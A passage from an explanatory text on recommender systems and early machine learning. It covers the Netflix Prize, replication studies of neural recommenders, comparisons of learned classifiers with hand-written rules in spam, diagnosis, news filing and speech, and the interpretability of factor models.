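One of Koren's results raises doubts about the scoring. He built a model with no factors, only biases that could change with time and with the number of films a person had rated that day. He suspected that people who rate many films in one sitting mostly recall the ones they loved or hated. The model scored 0.9278, clearly better than Cinematch, but it cannot make personal recommendations because it contains nothing about which kinds of film a particular person prefers.

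Netflix awarded two $50,000 progress prizes before the $1 million prize. BellKor, a team whose members included Koren, Bell and Volinsky, won the first in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43%. BellKor and another team, BigChaos, together won the second in 2008 with an improvement of 9.46%. A larger alliance, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won the $1 million in 2009. Its score on the public leaderboard was 0.8554.

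No single model came close to that. The winners blended hundreds of sets of predictions, training further models to decide how much weight to give each set in each case. Blending works because different methods make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Koren found that letting some models overfit the training data made them worse alone but improved the blend. One blend, which used decision trees to combine 454 sets, scored 0.8603.

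Most of the models in the team's earlier winning entries were forms of factorisation, but neural networks also contributed. These included restricted Boltzmann machines, which have one hidden layer and learn which patterns of ratings are likely. The best of them scored 0.8928 on its own. Other neural networks helped blend the models' predictions, and did so more accurately than the decision trees.

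### What Netflix used

The winners of the first progress prize had to share their code, which Netflix studied. Amatriain (2013), then at Netflix, describes the outcome in *Big & Personal*. The entry combined 107 algorithms and took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix chose the two best, a factorisation model with an RMSE of 0.8914 and a restricted Boltzmann machine with 0.8990. A simple blend of the two scored 0.88, so they achieved most of the improvement of the full 107. Engineers had to adapt them to handle 5 billion ratings and a constant flow of new ones. Both were still in use in 2013.

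Netflix tested some of the additional methods from the final winning entry but concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. People also do not rate the same film consistently, which may have made the remaining error hard to reduce with any method. Amatriain thought the limit this placed on accuracy was fairly close to the contest's target.

By then the company was mainly streaming films, and it could record what people played, searched for and abandoned. Ordering the titles on a page well mattered more than predicting star ratings accurately. People may not want to watch a film on a given evening even if they would give it five stars. Amatriain describes predicted ratings as just one input to the ranking, alongside popularity, recent viewing and many others.

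### Neural recommenders and their replications

During the 2010s, researchers published many recommenders built on deep neural networks and reported steady progress. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tested this claim in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* They found 18 articles from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed deep learning for choosing a short list of items to recommend, but could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They then ran simple methods on the same data with the same scoring code, tuning each with 35 trials.

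Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. Some of these simple methods were neighbourhood methods, and others took short random walks along the links between users and the items they had chosen. The seventh neural method beat the simple methods, but it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On a small set of product reviews, one neural method put the right item in its top five for 42% of users, while showing everyone the same list of the most popular items did so for 54%.

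A larger study by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. The main cause seems to be weak comparisons, in which researchers tuned their own methods more carefully than their rivals' or compared new neural methods only with earlier neural ones.

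Rendle and colleagues found the same problem on MovieLens 10M, a public set of 10 million film ratings. In published comparisons, plain factorisation had achieved an RMSE of 0.783 at best, and five years of newer methods had lowered the best RMSE to 0.7634. With careful tuning, plain factorisation reached 0.7720, and a version fitted by a different statistical procedure reached 0.7633. Adding time and implicit feedback, both ideas from the Netflix Prize, lowered the error to 0.7485. The researchers acknowledge that the newer methods might also have improved with more tuning. The Netflix contest had avoided the problem because anyone could gain by making an old method work better, whereas journals rarely publish such results.

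In another replication, *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a neural network should replace the dot product. Like matrix factorisation, neural collaborative filtering, a popular design, gives each user and item a list of numbers, but it uses a small network to combine the two lists into a score. For each user, the test hid one item the user had chosen and mixed it with 100 random ones. The table gives the percentage of users for whom each method ranked the hidden item in its top ten.

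| Method | MovieLens | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 45.4 | 27.4 |
| Neural network plus dot product | 70.9 | 87.8 |
| Factorisation, earlier replication | 71.1 | 87.6 |
| Factorisation, tuned by Rendle and colleagues | 72.9 | 89.0 |

Factorisation has the advantage that multiplication is built in. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, including a dot product, but it has to learn how to multiply from examples. A network of the kind Rendle and colleagues tested uses about 74,000 parameters to combine lists of 64 numbers, while a dot product uses none. With limited data, this extra flexibility mostly makes the network more prone to error. A decision tree has the same disadvantage against naive Bayes when there are few examples.

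Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) replied with a theoretical analysis in *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*. They found that very large versions of the two designs can express similar things, and that the setting determines which one predicts better on new cases. Rendle and colleagues had noted that many of the best networks for language and images use a dot product in their last layer, and they had not argued against deep networks in general.

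### When deep learning began to help

Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that at Netflix, too, deep networks at first brought no significant improvement over well-tuned simpler methods. The data recorded only which users had watched which titles. A network processing a photograph has to identify edges from pixels and objects from edges, but here the items were already identified, so adding layers had little benefit.

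The networks did much better once the engineers added other kinds of information, such as the time of viewing. People watch more children's programmes in the afternoon and more horror films before Halloween. Earlier models had to divide time into hand-chosen periods such as days or weeks. When the engineers gave a network the exact times instead, its ranking on past data improved by over 30 percentage points more than it did with divided time.

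Some networks that made large gains on past data showed no gain when Netflix tried them on its members, and a few did worse. A recommender may learn to predict the next click well, while the company wants people to be satisfied months later. Steck and colleagues argue that a more powerful model makes this mismatch worse, because it solves the wrong problem more accurately. They also found the networks harder to explain.

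Many newer recommenders represent a person's history as a sequence of events and predict the next one, much as a language model does with the words in a sentence. They can therefore use the order of events, which plain factorisation ignores. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes one with a billion parameters, not counting those in its input and output layers, trained on trillions of recorded actions. Making the model larger helped more on some tasks than on others. To address the cold-start problem, the designers also had it use descriptions of titles, so that it could score ones nobody had watched yet.

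Netflix has gone further by using a language model. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a member's viewing history, device and time of day into text. The company starts from a publicly available language model, trains it on Netflix data, then trains it again to rank titles. Without this training, such models recommend too many famous titles and invent ones that Netflix does not have. The final version scores the whole catalogue at once, so it cannot invent a title.

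In a large trial with members, GenRec did significantly better than the existing system, which relied on thousands of hand-designed features. People still make many choices about its input, such as leaving out very short plays, shortening long runs of episodes, and describing important titles in more detail. Careful selection cut the text to about a third of its length with almost no loss in ranking quality. YouTube, Spotify and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have also built recommenders on language models.

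### Does the older result still hold?

Older recommendation methods still perform well against newer ones on many public benchmarks. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined newer neural recommenders that try to infer what a user is looking for, and found older methods highly competitive with them. *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?* (Petrov, Chandar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that use the order of events. It compared a strong recommender based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind present language models, with two methods that only count how often one item follows another. These two methods add up the evidence from each item in a person's history, giving more weight to recent ones, but don't account for combinations of earlier items.

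The better of the two counting methods beat the transformer by 15% to 38% on three Amazon datasets and by 4% on a dataset of a million film ratings. On a dataset of 20 million film ratings, it did 27% worse. One exception among five datasets is not enough to establish that the amount of data made the difference. Petrov and colleagues conclude only that most of these benchmarks cannot be used to tell whether a complex sequence model is any better, and they do not extend this claim to the systems that companies run.

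Public benchmarks also tend to leave out the information that helped most at Netflix. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of replication work at the field's main conference, found that even the replications reuse a limited set of data and methods. A simple method's win on such data is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform at a company that has data on the time, the device, the plot and billions of other viewings.

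The most direct comparison for a working service comes from Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million US Netflix users, then estimated how much viewing would fall if the company replaced its recommender. Going back to matrix factorisation would reduce viewing by 4%, showing everyone the most popular titles by 12%, and recommending titles at random by 16%.

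These are estimates from a model, and most of the researchers worked for Netflix. But they checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed what people saw, and its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. If the estimates are about right, matrix factorisation would provide two-thirds of the extra viewing that the present system gains over a list of popular titles. The remaining third matters a good deal to a company of that size, and going back to matrix factorisation would also make what people watch less varied.

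## Did these methods really outperform hand-written rules?

Matrix factorisation became known for beating other learned recommenders in the Netflix Prize, so the contest is no evidence that it would beat recommendations worked out by hand. The obvious hand-made alternative was the Music Genome Project, in which Pandora's analysts scored songs, but the contest had no equivalent for films. The main tests of latent semantic analysis did not include a rule-based method either. Its inventors compared it with word matching, which is also automatic, and with people taking a vocabulary test.

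Most comparisons with rules, experts or hand-chosen measurements come from other tasks, and the results are mixed. Naive Bayes clearly beat hand-written patterns at catching junk mail. But throughout the 1990s, a rule-based system had the highest published score for filing Reuters news stories, although no other system was evaluated on the same test.

### Junk mail

*An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) tested naive Bayes against the 58 keyword patterns in Microsoft's Outlook 2000. One pattern matched messages containing ",000", "!!" and "$". The test used 1,099 messages received by one of the researchers, including 481 spam messages. An address book can let mail from regular correspondents through unchecked, so the researchers kept only the first five legitimate messages from each sender. They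 trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the mail, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every message had been tested once.

When all mistakes counted equally, the best version of naive Bayes caught 84% of the spam and the patterns caught 53%. When naive Bayes marked a message as spam, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 95% for the patterns. In total, naive Bayes made about 97 mistakes and the patterns made 239.

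The researchers also tried higher penalties for losing a legitimate message. The table shows the total penalty with no filter divided by the total penalty with each filter. A value below 1 means the user would be better off without the filter.

| Penalty for losing one letter, in missed spams | Naive Bayes | Keyword patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 2.01 |
| 9 | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| 999 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

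The highest penalty suits a filter that deletes messages before the user sees them. At that setting naive Bayes blocked only about three of the 618 legitimate messages, but the penalty for those three was greater than the penalty for letting all 481 spam messages through. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that such filters need a safeguard, such as returning a blocked message to its sender with a request to resend it to a private address.

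Naive Bayes had some advantages in this test. It learned from the mail of the person whose messages it had to sort, while Microsoft had written its patterns for everyone. The researchers also reported results for the number of word features that scored best on the test itself. Someone who tuned the patterns to this mailbox might have narrowed the gap, but few users have the time or skill for that, and they would have to keep doing it as spam changed. Naive Bayes beat the patterns even with very little training mail.

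A second study, *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, tested both naive Bayes and a filter that compares each new message with the most similar stored ones. Both learned filters clearly outperformed the keyword patterns.

### Medical diagnosis

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues tested a naive Bayes program at the General Infirmary in Leeds. Over 11 months they studied 304 patients who arrived with sudden abdominal pain. A registrar, a mid-level doctor, examined each patient, and the team entered the findings into the computer. The program then calculated the probability of each of seven diagnoses. The doctors treating the patient did not see the result.

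The program's most probable diagnosis was right for 91.8% of the patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors identified 75. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients whose pain had no serious cause, and the doctors did so in 27. This mistake can lead to an unnecessary operation.

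The comparison favoured the doctors in one respect, because the senior ones often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The team also counted ten cases as failures by the program. Eight of these patients had conditions that were not among its seven diagnoses, and the doctors could not agree on what to enter for the other two.

Doctors later used the program in a trial at several hospitals, with results published in 1986. The accuracy of their initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Some of the improvement may have come from the standard form on which doctors had to record their findings, since using the form could have improved their examinations by itself.

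The Leeds program beat doctors, but so could a program built from hand-written rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Under one of its best-known rules, a bacterium is probably a streptococcus if it is round, grows in chains and keeps a particular dye. Each such conclusion had a number for the strength of the evidence, which was 0.7 in this case.

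*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five infectious disease specialists from the Stanford faculty, three less experienced people and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged every prescription without knowing who had written it, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

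| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (%) |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 |
| Best of the five Stanford specialists | 62.5 |
| Average of the five | 55.5 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5 |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 45 |
| Medical student | 30 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is too few to matter. The result does support the conclusion that the program prescribed about as well as the specialists. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection. So did the doctors who had originally treated the patients, but partly by prescribing more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

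The judges often disagreed with one another, which helps explain why MYCIN won with a score of only 65%. In one case, most of them agreed with its choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two rated it unacceptable. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success partly to its detailed knowledge, which came from specialists' experience, published cases and hundreds of hospital records. MYCIN's rules therefore drew partly on data, although people wrote them.

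Neither study shows whether learning or rules are better for diagnosis, because the two studies covered different diseases, used different measures and compared their programs with different people. Researchers who later compared methods for diagnosing abdominal pain saw little point in pursuing knowledge-based programs to improve accuracy. They still preferred looking up similar past patients to using naive Bayes, because the lookup method was more accountable.

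### News stories

*A News Story Categorization System* (Hayes, Knecht and Cellio) describes a smaller news-filing program that Carnegie Group built before Construe. It assigned six of the 72 categories that human filers used, including metals, war and disorders (such as riots). The program first looked for words and phrases that suggested a category, giving two points for a strong clue and one for a weak one. A story with at least four points for conflict became a candidate for both war and disorders. The program then looked for evidence to decide between them. For instance, mentions of Iran and Iraq confirmed war, while the word "tennis" ruled out both categories, so a report of a "pitched battle" at Wimbledon was not filed under war.

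Hayes and colleagues tested the program on 500 stories that its developers had not seen. On average, it found 84% of the stories that belonged in a category (its recall), and 72% of its assignments were correct (its precision). Because the human filers had been inconsistent and some categories were vague, the researchers asked a colleague outside the project to judge each disagreement, without telling her which choice was the program's. They counted debatable cases in the program's favour, and both averages rose to 93%. By the same procedure, the human filers had a recall of 94% and a precision of 100%.

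The human filers mostly forgot a category or applied it inconsistently, whereas the program made errors in interpreting how a story used its words. It filed a report on competition between makers of disposable nappies under disorders because the story described a "war" with a series of "battles". It put an article about the Pope's visit to Colombia under metals because the article included background on emerald mines.

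The full system, Construe, reached a breakeven point, where precision and recall are equal, of about 90%. At Reuters it replaced the people who indexed one of the company's information services, and its overall accuracy was comparable to theirs. Learned classifiers did not match Construe's score for years. *Feature Selection and Feature Extraction for Text Categorization* (Lewis, 1992) tested a close relative of naive Bayes on 6,746 Reuters stories and reached 65%. *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization* (Dumais, Platt and colleagues, 1998) trained classifiers on 9,603 stories and tested them on 3,299 later ones. Naive Bayes scored 75.2%, and the best method, a linear support vector machine, scored 87.0%. A linear support vector machine adds up word weights, as naive Bayes does, but training sets them to leave the widest possible gap between the stories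 inside and outside a category.

The remaining three-point gap does not show that the rules were more accurate. Sebastiani points out that nobody tested another classifier on Construe's test stories, and that it is unclear whether those stories were a random selection or a favourable one. Lewis thought they might be easier than his own. Some versions of the Reuters collection also contained many stories with no category labels, which distorted the scores. The figures are consistent with either approach being somewhat more accurate, so they do not support the claim that early learned classifiers beat good hand-written rules at this task.

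Hayes and colleagues had considered letting a statistical method choose the words and phrases, but decided against it because they believed people could draw finer distinctions, for example by counting a word only when certain other words did not follow it. They admitted they had no direct evidence. Lewis's experiments gave their view some support. When he represented stories by automatically extracted phrases instead of single words, the results got worse, partly because most phrases were too rare for useful statistics. But the 1998 results suggest that single words with well-chosen weights could make up for much of what was missing.

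Rules seem to have done better in at least one related task. Schrodt and Donald wanted to turn news reports about international affairs into data on who had done what to whom. Their learned system was right about 90 to 95% of the time on its training examples but only 40 to 60% on new ones, a clear case of overfitting. A second, rule-based system with 500 patterns was right about 70 to 80% of the time. The two systems worked on different collections of text, so this is not a strict comparison.

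### Faces and speech

In face recognition, statistical methods competed mainly with the hand-chosen measurements of the early programs. Written rules were never a strong alternative, because people recognise faces easily but, as *The Logic of Clinical Judgment* points out, can describe the evidence they use only very poorly and vaguely.

In 1993 Roberto Brunelli and Tomaso Poggio compared the two approaches on four photographs of each of 47 people. One program found the parts of the face and took 35 measurements, such as the width of the nose, the position of the mouth and the shape of the chin. The other stored patches of each person's photograph (templates) showing the eyes, nose, mouth and whole face, and checked how closely they matched a new picture. The program that used measurements identified about 90% of the test faces, and the one that used templates identified all of them.

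This is good evidence that the measurements discarded useful information or were not accurate enough. It is weaker evidence that learning outperforms hand-written rules, because Brunelli and Poggio chose which parts of the face to use as templates, and the program stored pieces of photographs without fitting a general model of faces. The result is also weak evidence about eigenfaces, which did no better than direct pixel comparison in tests by Belhumeur and colleagues. All the photographs were frontal and taken under controlled conditions, so a perfect score on 47 people does not mean that templates would work on news photographs.

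Speech recognition had a longer tradition of expert rules. Engineers and linguists tried to write down how sounds vary with their neighbours, how words can sound and which sentences are grammatical. From 1972 Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated the task as a statistical guess instead. Given a recording A, its recogniser looked for the sequence of words W with the largest value of

$$P(A\mid W)\,P(W)$$

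This is Bayes' rule again. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which the group estimated from recordings. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which the group estimated largely by counting short word sequences in text. For example, "two" and "too" sound the same, but "two" appears far more often after "the last".

Nobody ran IBM's recogniser and the main hand-built ones on the same test. IBM did not compete in the best-known contest of the 1970s, a US defence research programme. The system that met the programme's targets in 1976 was Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, which interpreted about 95% of the test sentences correctly with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Harpy relied on a hand-written grammar that allowed only certain sentences, but part of its search method came from an earlier statistical system. By the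 late 1980s IBM's Tangora could transcribe dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, although each speaker had to train it first and pause between words.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison took place inside IBM. Jelinek recalled that speech recognition improved a great deal when the group replaced numbers based on experts' judgement with numbers estimated from recordings. This is the background to his much-repeated joke that the recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. Both versions used the same kind of statistical model, so the comparison was between two ways of setting its numbers. People still designed the model, and early versions used pronunciations written by hand.

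### What learning saved and what rules could still do

Learned methods could be worth using even when they were no more accurate, because they needed much less of the experts' time. According to Lewis, Construe took 9.5 person-years to build. The smaller program took about six person-months, or one for each category, as developers read stories, wrote patterns and revised them after looking at the mistakes. Dumais and colleagues could train a support vector machine for a new category in under two seconds on an ordinary computer. That figure excludes the work of labelling the 9,603 training stories, which people had already done.

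The learned classifiers also gave every story a score, so users could set their own threshold. Some rule-based systems gave more than a yes or no too. MYCIN graded its evidence and the news-filing program counted points, but people had to choose those numbers. Carnegie Group's developers found their thresholds by trial and error.

Developers could write rules from new knowledge before there were any examples to learn from. In one of the ten meningitis cases, the recommended treatment was a drug combination that had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, and MYCIN's developers had already added it. A program that learned from hospital records would have had to wait until enough patients had received the treatment. Rare cases are difficult for learning programs for the same reason. The Leeds program could not diagnose conditions outside its seven categories, and the Reuters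 collection had a category for castor oil with only one test story.

MYCIN could also explain its advice to a doctor who asked. With this in mind, its developers avoided Bayesian calculations in the part that selected drugs, because they wanted to use judgements that physicians could supply and would find familiar. Doctors still write rules of this kind. *Development and implementation of an etiology-based diagnostic framework for acute abdominal pain* presents a checklist for the same problem as the Leeds program, and its designers made simplicity one of their main principles.

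Many working systems combined rules and statistics, including AIR/X, a program for indexing scientific literature. Sebastiani reports that it had been in use since 1985, on collections with around 100,000 documents and 10,000 categories. Lewis put its breakeven score on a physics database at about 65%, the same as his own classifier's score on Reuters stories, though AIR/X's task was probably much harder because it had so many categories. He expected combining rules and statistics to be the best strategy for practical systems.

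Sahami and colleagues' junk filter was also a hybrid in a sense, because its best results depended on properties of junk mail that people had thought of. SpamAssassin uses hand-written tests, but its developers have used programs to set the points for each test by fitting them to large collections of sorted mail. The probability from its naive Bayes classifier earns points in the same way as any other test. A user who wants to know why a message went to the junk folder can see which tests it triggered and how many points each one added.

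## Could people understand what these early models had learned?

Users of SpamAssassin can understand its decisions because its developers wrote and named each test. The numbers in a learned model have no names unless each one corresponds to something people already recognise, such as a word. Naive Bayes comes closest to having named numbers, with one weight per word. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is at the other extreme, with factors that its inventors did not try to interpret.

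### Weights, pictures and factors

In the spam example, anyone who has the two piles of mail can check the weight of 3.00 for "winner" by recounting the messages that contain it. The weight also doesn't depend on which other words the filter uses, so it is easier to interpret than a weight in logistic regression, which can change when someone adds or removes another word.

The drawback is that the filter double counts words such as "winner" and "prize". Each weight correctly shows how well its word alone separates spam from other mail in the sorted examples, but not how much the word adds to the rest of the message. Someone who reads the two weights as separate evidence will make the same mistake as the filter.

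A spam filter with thousands of words has too many weights for anyone to take in at once. A person can sort them and look at the most extreme, but many small weights together may determine how a message is classified. Single decisions are easier to check, especially in Paul Graham's filter, which used only fifteen tokens for each message, so a user could redo the calculation in a few minutes.

People can look at an eigenface as a picture, but Turk and Pentland (1991) warned in *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces* that eigenfaces do not necessarily correspond to features such as eyes, ears and noses. Many look like distorted whole faces. Lee and Seung (1999) explain in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* that a program builds a face by adding some eigenfaces and subtracting others, so the others may cancel much of what any one eigenface contributes.

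This happens even with the four-pixel photographs. To brighten only the top of a face, the program has to add equal amounts of both eigenfaces, whose effects on the bottom cancel out. Neither eigenface represents the top half alone, so you need both weights to work out the top half's brightness.

Matrix factorisation gives each film a value on each factor, and people guess what a factor means by looking at the films with the highest and lowest values. Koren and colleagues did this for the first two factors in the Netflix data. The first ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The second ran from quirky, critically acclaimed independent films to formulaic mainstream ones, such as *Armageddon*. The combinations also made sense. *Kill Bill* was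 both lowbrow and arty, while *The Sound of Music* was serious and mainstream.

These descriptions are convincing, but the researchers already knew the films, and they did not test whether other people would describe the factors the same way. Two factors also leave out a lot. They placed *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* next to each other, and only the third factor separated them. The competitive models had dozens or hundreds of factors, and Koren and colleagues accepted that some might be "completely uninterpretable dimensions".

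In the nine titles used to illustrate LSA, the first factor is roughly about using computers and the second about graph theory. Even in this deliberately simple example, the third factor is hard to name. "System", "EPS", "human", "trees" and "graph" have positive weights on it, while "response", "time" and "user" have negative ones.

The table applies Lipton's three senses of interpretability to the four methods.

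| Method | Can a person work through one result? (simulatability) | Do the parts have meanings? (decomposability) | Do people understand the fitting? (algorithmic transparency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Yes, for a short message | Yes, each weight belongs to a word | Yes, it consists of counting |
| Eigenfaces | No, there are too many pixels | Partly, as pictures | Yes, there is an exact solution |
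| Matrix factorisation | Only with few factors | Sometimes, for the leading factors | Partly, since it may miss the best solution |
| LSA | Only for very small examples | Rarely | Yes, there is an exact solution |

### Twenty-one factors or a hundred

Earlier researchers had chosen factors for their meaning. In the 1963 follow-up to Maron's experiment, Borko and Bernick wanted to derive subject categories from documents instead of inventing them in advance. They started with 90 clue words and 260 abstracts about computers, and calculated how strongly each pair of words tended to occur together. They then used factor analysis, a group of methods closely related to the singular value decomposition (SVD), to look for a few factors that could account for the many correlations. After trying several sets of factors, they kept 21 that they could interpret, and these became the categories.

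They needed named factors so that people could file documents under them. The test also required names, because somebody had to sort the abstracts by hand to establish the right answers. In a later experiment with different clue words, their program agreed with people on about 56% of new abstracts, compared with 58% for Maron's probability formula using the same categories. Scoring documents by these readable factors was therefore about as accurate as the main alternative.

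"We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors," wrote Deerwester and colleagues, adding that they had no interest in visualising or understanding the factor space. They chose the number of factors by how well searches performed. On the MED abstracts, mean precision rose from .25 with 10 factors to .52 with 100. They suspected that earlier attempts to use factors for handling documents had been of limited use partly because those attempts kept only 7, 13 or 21 factors.

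This is the clearest early case of researchers choosing accuracy over meaning. The results don't show that Borko and Bernick lost half their accuracy by insisting on factors they could name, because nobody ran the two methods on the same task. Borko and Bernick were sorting documents into categories, while Deerwester and colleagues were ranking them for a search. Giving up names also mattered much less for a search engine, because its users see a ranked list of documents and never have to look at the factors.

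The improvement on MED came from using more factors, not from leaving them unnamed. Someone could have replaced the 100 factors with 100 others that were easier to describe, and every search would have returned the same results.

### Why factors resist names

Suppose a recommender describes three films by how much action and romance they contain. Omar likes only action, so his factors are (1, 0), and Lena likes only romance, so hers are (0, 1). The last two columns of the table give the dot products, which are the stars the model adds to each person's baseline.

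| Film | Action, romance | Sum, difference | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War film | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Love story | 0, 2 | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wartime romance | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model could instead describe each film by the sum and difference of its action and romance. Omar's factors then become (0.5, 0.5) and Lena's become (0.5, −0.5). For Omar and the war film, the dot product is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, as before, and the other five predictions stay the same.

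Someone who saw the action and romance factors would say the model had learned about two kinds of film, while someone who saw their sum and difference would say it had learned how intense a film is and whether it leans towards action or romance. More ratings could never show which description is right, because the two versions make identical predictions for every film and every user.

The same thing is possible in any model of this kind. Let U be the table of film factors and V the table of user factors, and let R be any square table that has an inverse, meaning another table R⁻¹ that undoes its effect. Then

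$$UV=(UR)(R^{-1}V)$$

In the example, R is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

With 100 factors, R has 10,000 entries, and almost any values for them give an alternative set of factors that makes the same predictions. Regularisation, the penalty on large values, rules out many of these alternatives but leaves infinitely many, because an R that only rotates the axes doesn't change the length of any list of factors, so the penalty stays the same. When a program fits all the factors together, its starting values can determine which version it finds.

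SVD avoids this ambiguity because its factors must be at right angles and in order of importance, which normally leaves only their plus and minus signs undetermined. For Omar and Lena's table, SVD gives the sum and the difference, apart from scale. The sum accounts for 6 of the 10 units in the sum of squares, more than any other single factor could. These requirements are a mathematical convention and aren't based on which description people would find natural.

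The first SVD factor also depends on which films are in the table. Adding a fourth film, a war film with the same predictions as the one already there, changes the factor from an equal mixture of the two tastes to almost pure action, with weights of 0.97 for action and 0.23 for romance. Omar and Lena's tastes have not changed, but anyone naming the factor would now choose a different name.

Eigenfaces have the same problem. Rotating the seven eigenfaces in Turk and Pentland's system would produce seven different pictures but leave all the distances between faces the same, just as rotating FaceNet's embeddings would. In LSA, rotation leaves all the cosines unchanged. Naive Bayes doesn't have this problem because each of its weights belongs to a particular word.

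### Turning the axes

Psychologists had faced this problem decades earlier, when they tried to reduce many test scores or personality traits to a few underlying factors. *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934) describes a study in which 1,300 people each thought of somebody they knew well and underlined the adjectives that described that person. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among 60 adjectives.

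Thurstone explained why he could not just name the five factors by comparing the adjectives to points on a ball, with related ones close together. The correlations determine how far apart the points are, but nothing determines where the axes through the ball should go. He therefore looked for clusters of points, which stay together however the axes are turned. "Friendly", "congenial", "broad-minded", "generous" and "cheerful" formed one cluster, and "persevering", "hard-working" and "systematic" another.

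Clusters are more stable than axes, but they do not always exist. Thurstone pointed out that a few factors might account for a whole set of tests that contained no clusters. A factor can also be hard to name even when its pattern is clear. In a study of about 380 students, the main factor had approval of birth control, easy divorce and communism at one end, and approval of the church and prohibition at the other. Thurstone could not tell whether to call it conservatism or religion.

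Factor analysts often rotate the axes to make the factors easier to describe. They commonly aim to give each factor a few large values and many close to zero. For the three films, this would mean using action and romance as the axes rather than their sum and difference. Rotation doesn't change the predictions, so it makes the factors easier to interpret without reducing accuracy.

But different rotation rules can produce different axes, and a person still has to name them. Borko regarded his names for rotated factors as hypotheses about their meaning. Rotation also doesn't reduce the number of factors, so if a good search needs 100, someone has to interpret all of them.

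### Adding without subtracting

Lee and Seung found another way to make factors more readable. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, also approximates a table by the product of two thinner ones, but it allows no negative numbers in either, so the program can add factors together but cannot use one to cancel another. For the three films, this rules out the sum and difference, which need negative numbers for the love story and for Lena.

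Lee and Seung tested non-negative matrix factorization on 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, using 49 factors. Principal component analysis produced the usual eigenfaces. The non-negative method produced small patches that resembled mouths, noses and other parts of the face, in various positions and shapes. It built each face from only some of these patches.

They also applied it to encyclopedia articles, with 200 factors, and it grouped related words. To represent the article on the US Constitution, it combined a factor containing "supreme" and "court" with one containing "president" and "congress". The word "lead" was prominent in two factors, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel" and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". A reader could therefore see two of its meanings separately, whereas LSA averages a word's meanings into one position.

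Forbidding negative numbers does not always produce parts, though. A program could build the original four-pixel photographs of Ann, Bea and Cat from a bright top half and a bright bottom half. It could also use the whole photographs of Bea and Cat as its two factors, because Ann's photograph is about 1.14 times Bea's plus 0.07 times Cat's. Both pairs of factors reproduce the photographs exactly without negative numbers. Parts are easier to find when some examples don't contain them, such as the war film, which has no romance.

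Lee and Seung did not expect their method to find parts in every collection. Pictures of objects from very different angles, or of objects with many moving joints, would probably need a model with several layers. The method also lacks some of SVD's mathematical advantages. Its fitting procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best, and by Eckart and Young's theorem the method's squared error can never be smaller than that of an SVD with the same number of factors.

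### Topics and the odd word out

Topic models use non-negative numbers too, but treat them as probabilities. A topic gives every word a probability, and each document is a mixture of topics. The probability that a word in document d will be w is

$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_z P(w\mid z)\,P(z\mid d)$$

where z runs over the topics. Suppose an article is 70% about computers and 30% about business, and "software" has a probability of 0.02 in the computer topic and 0.002 in the business topic. The probability of "software" at any given place in the article is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0146.

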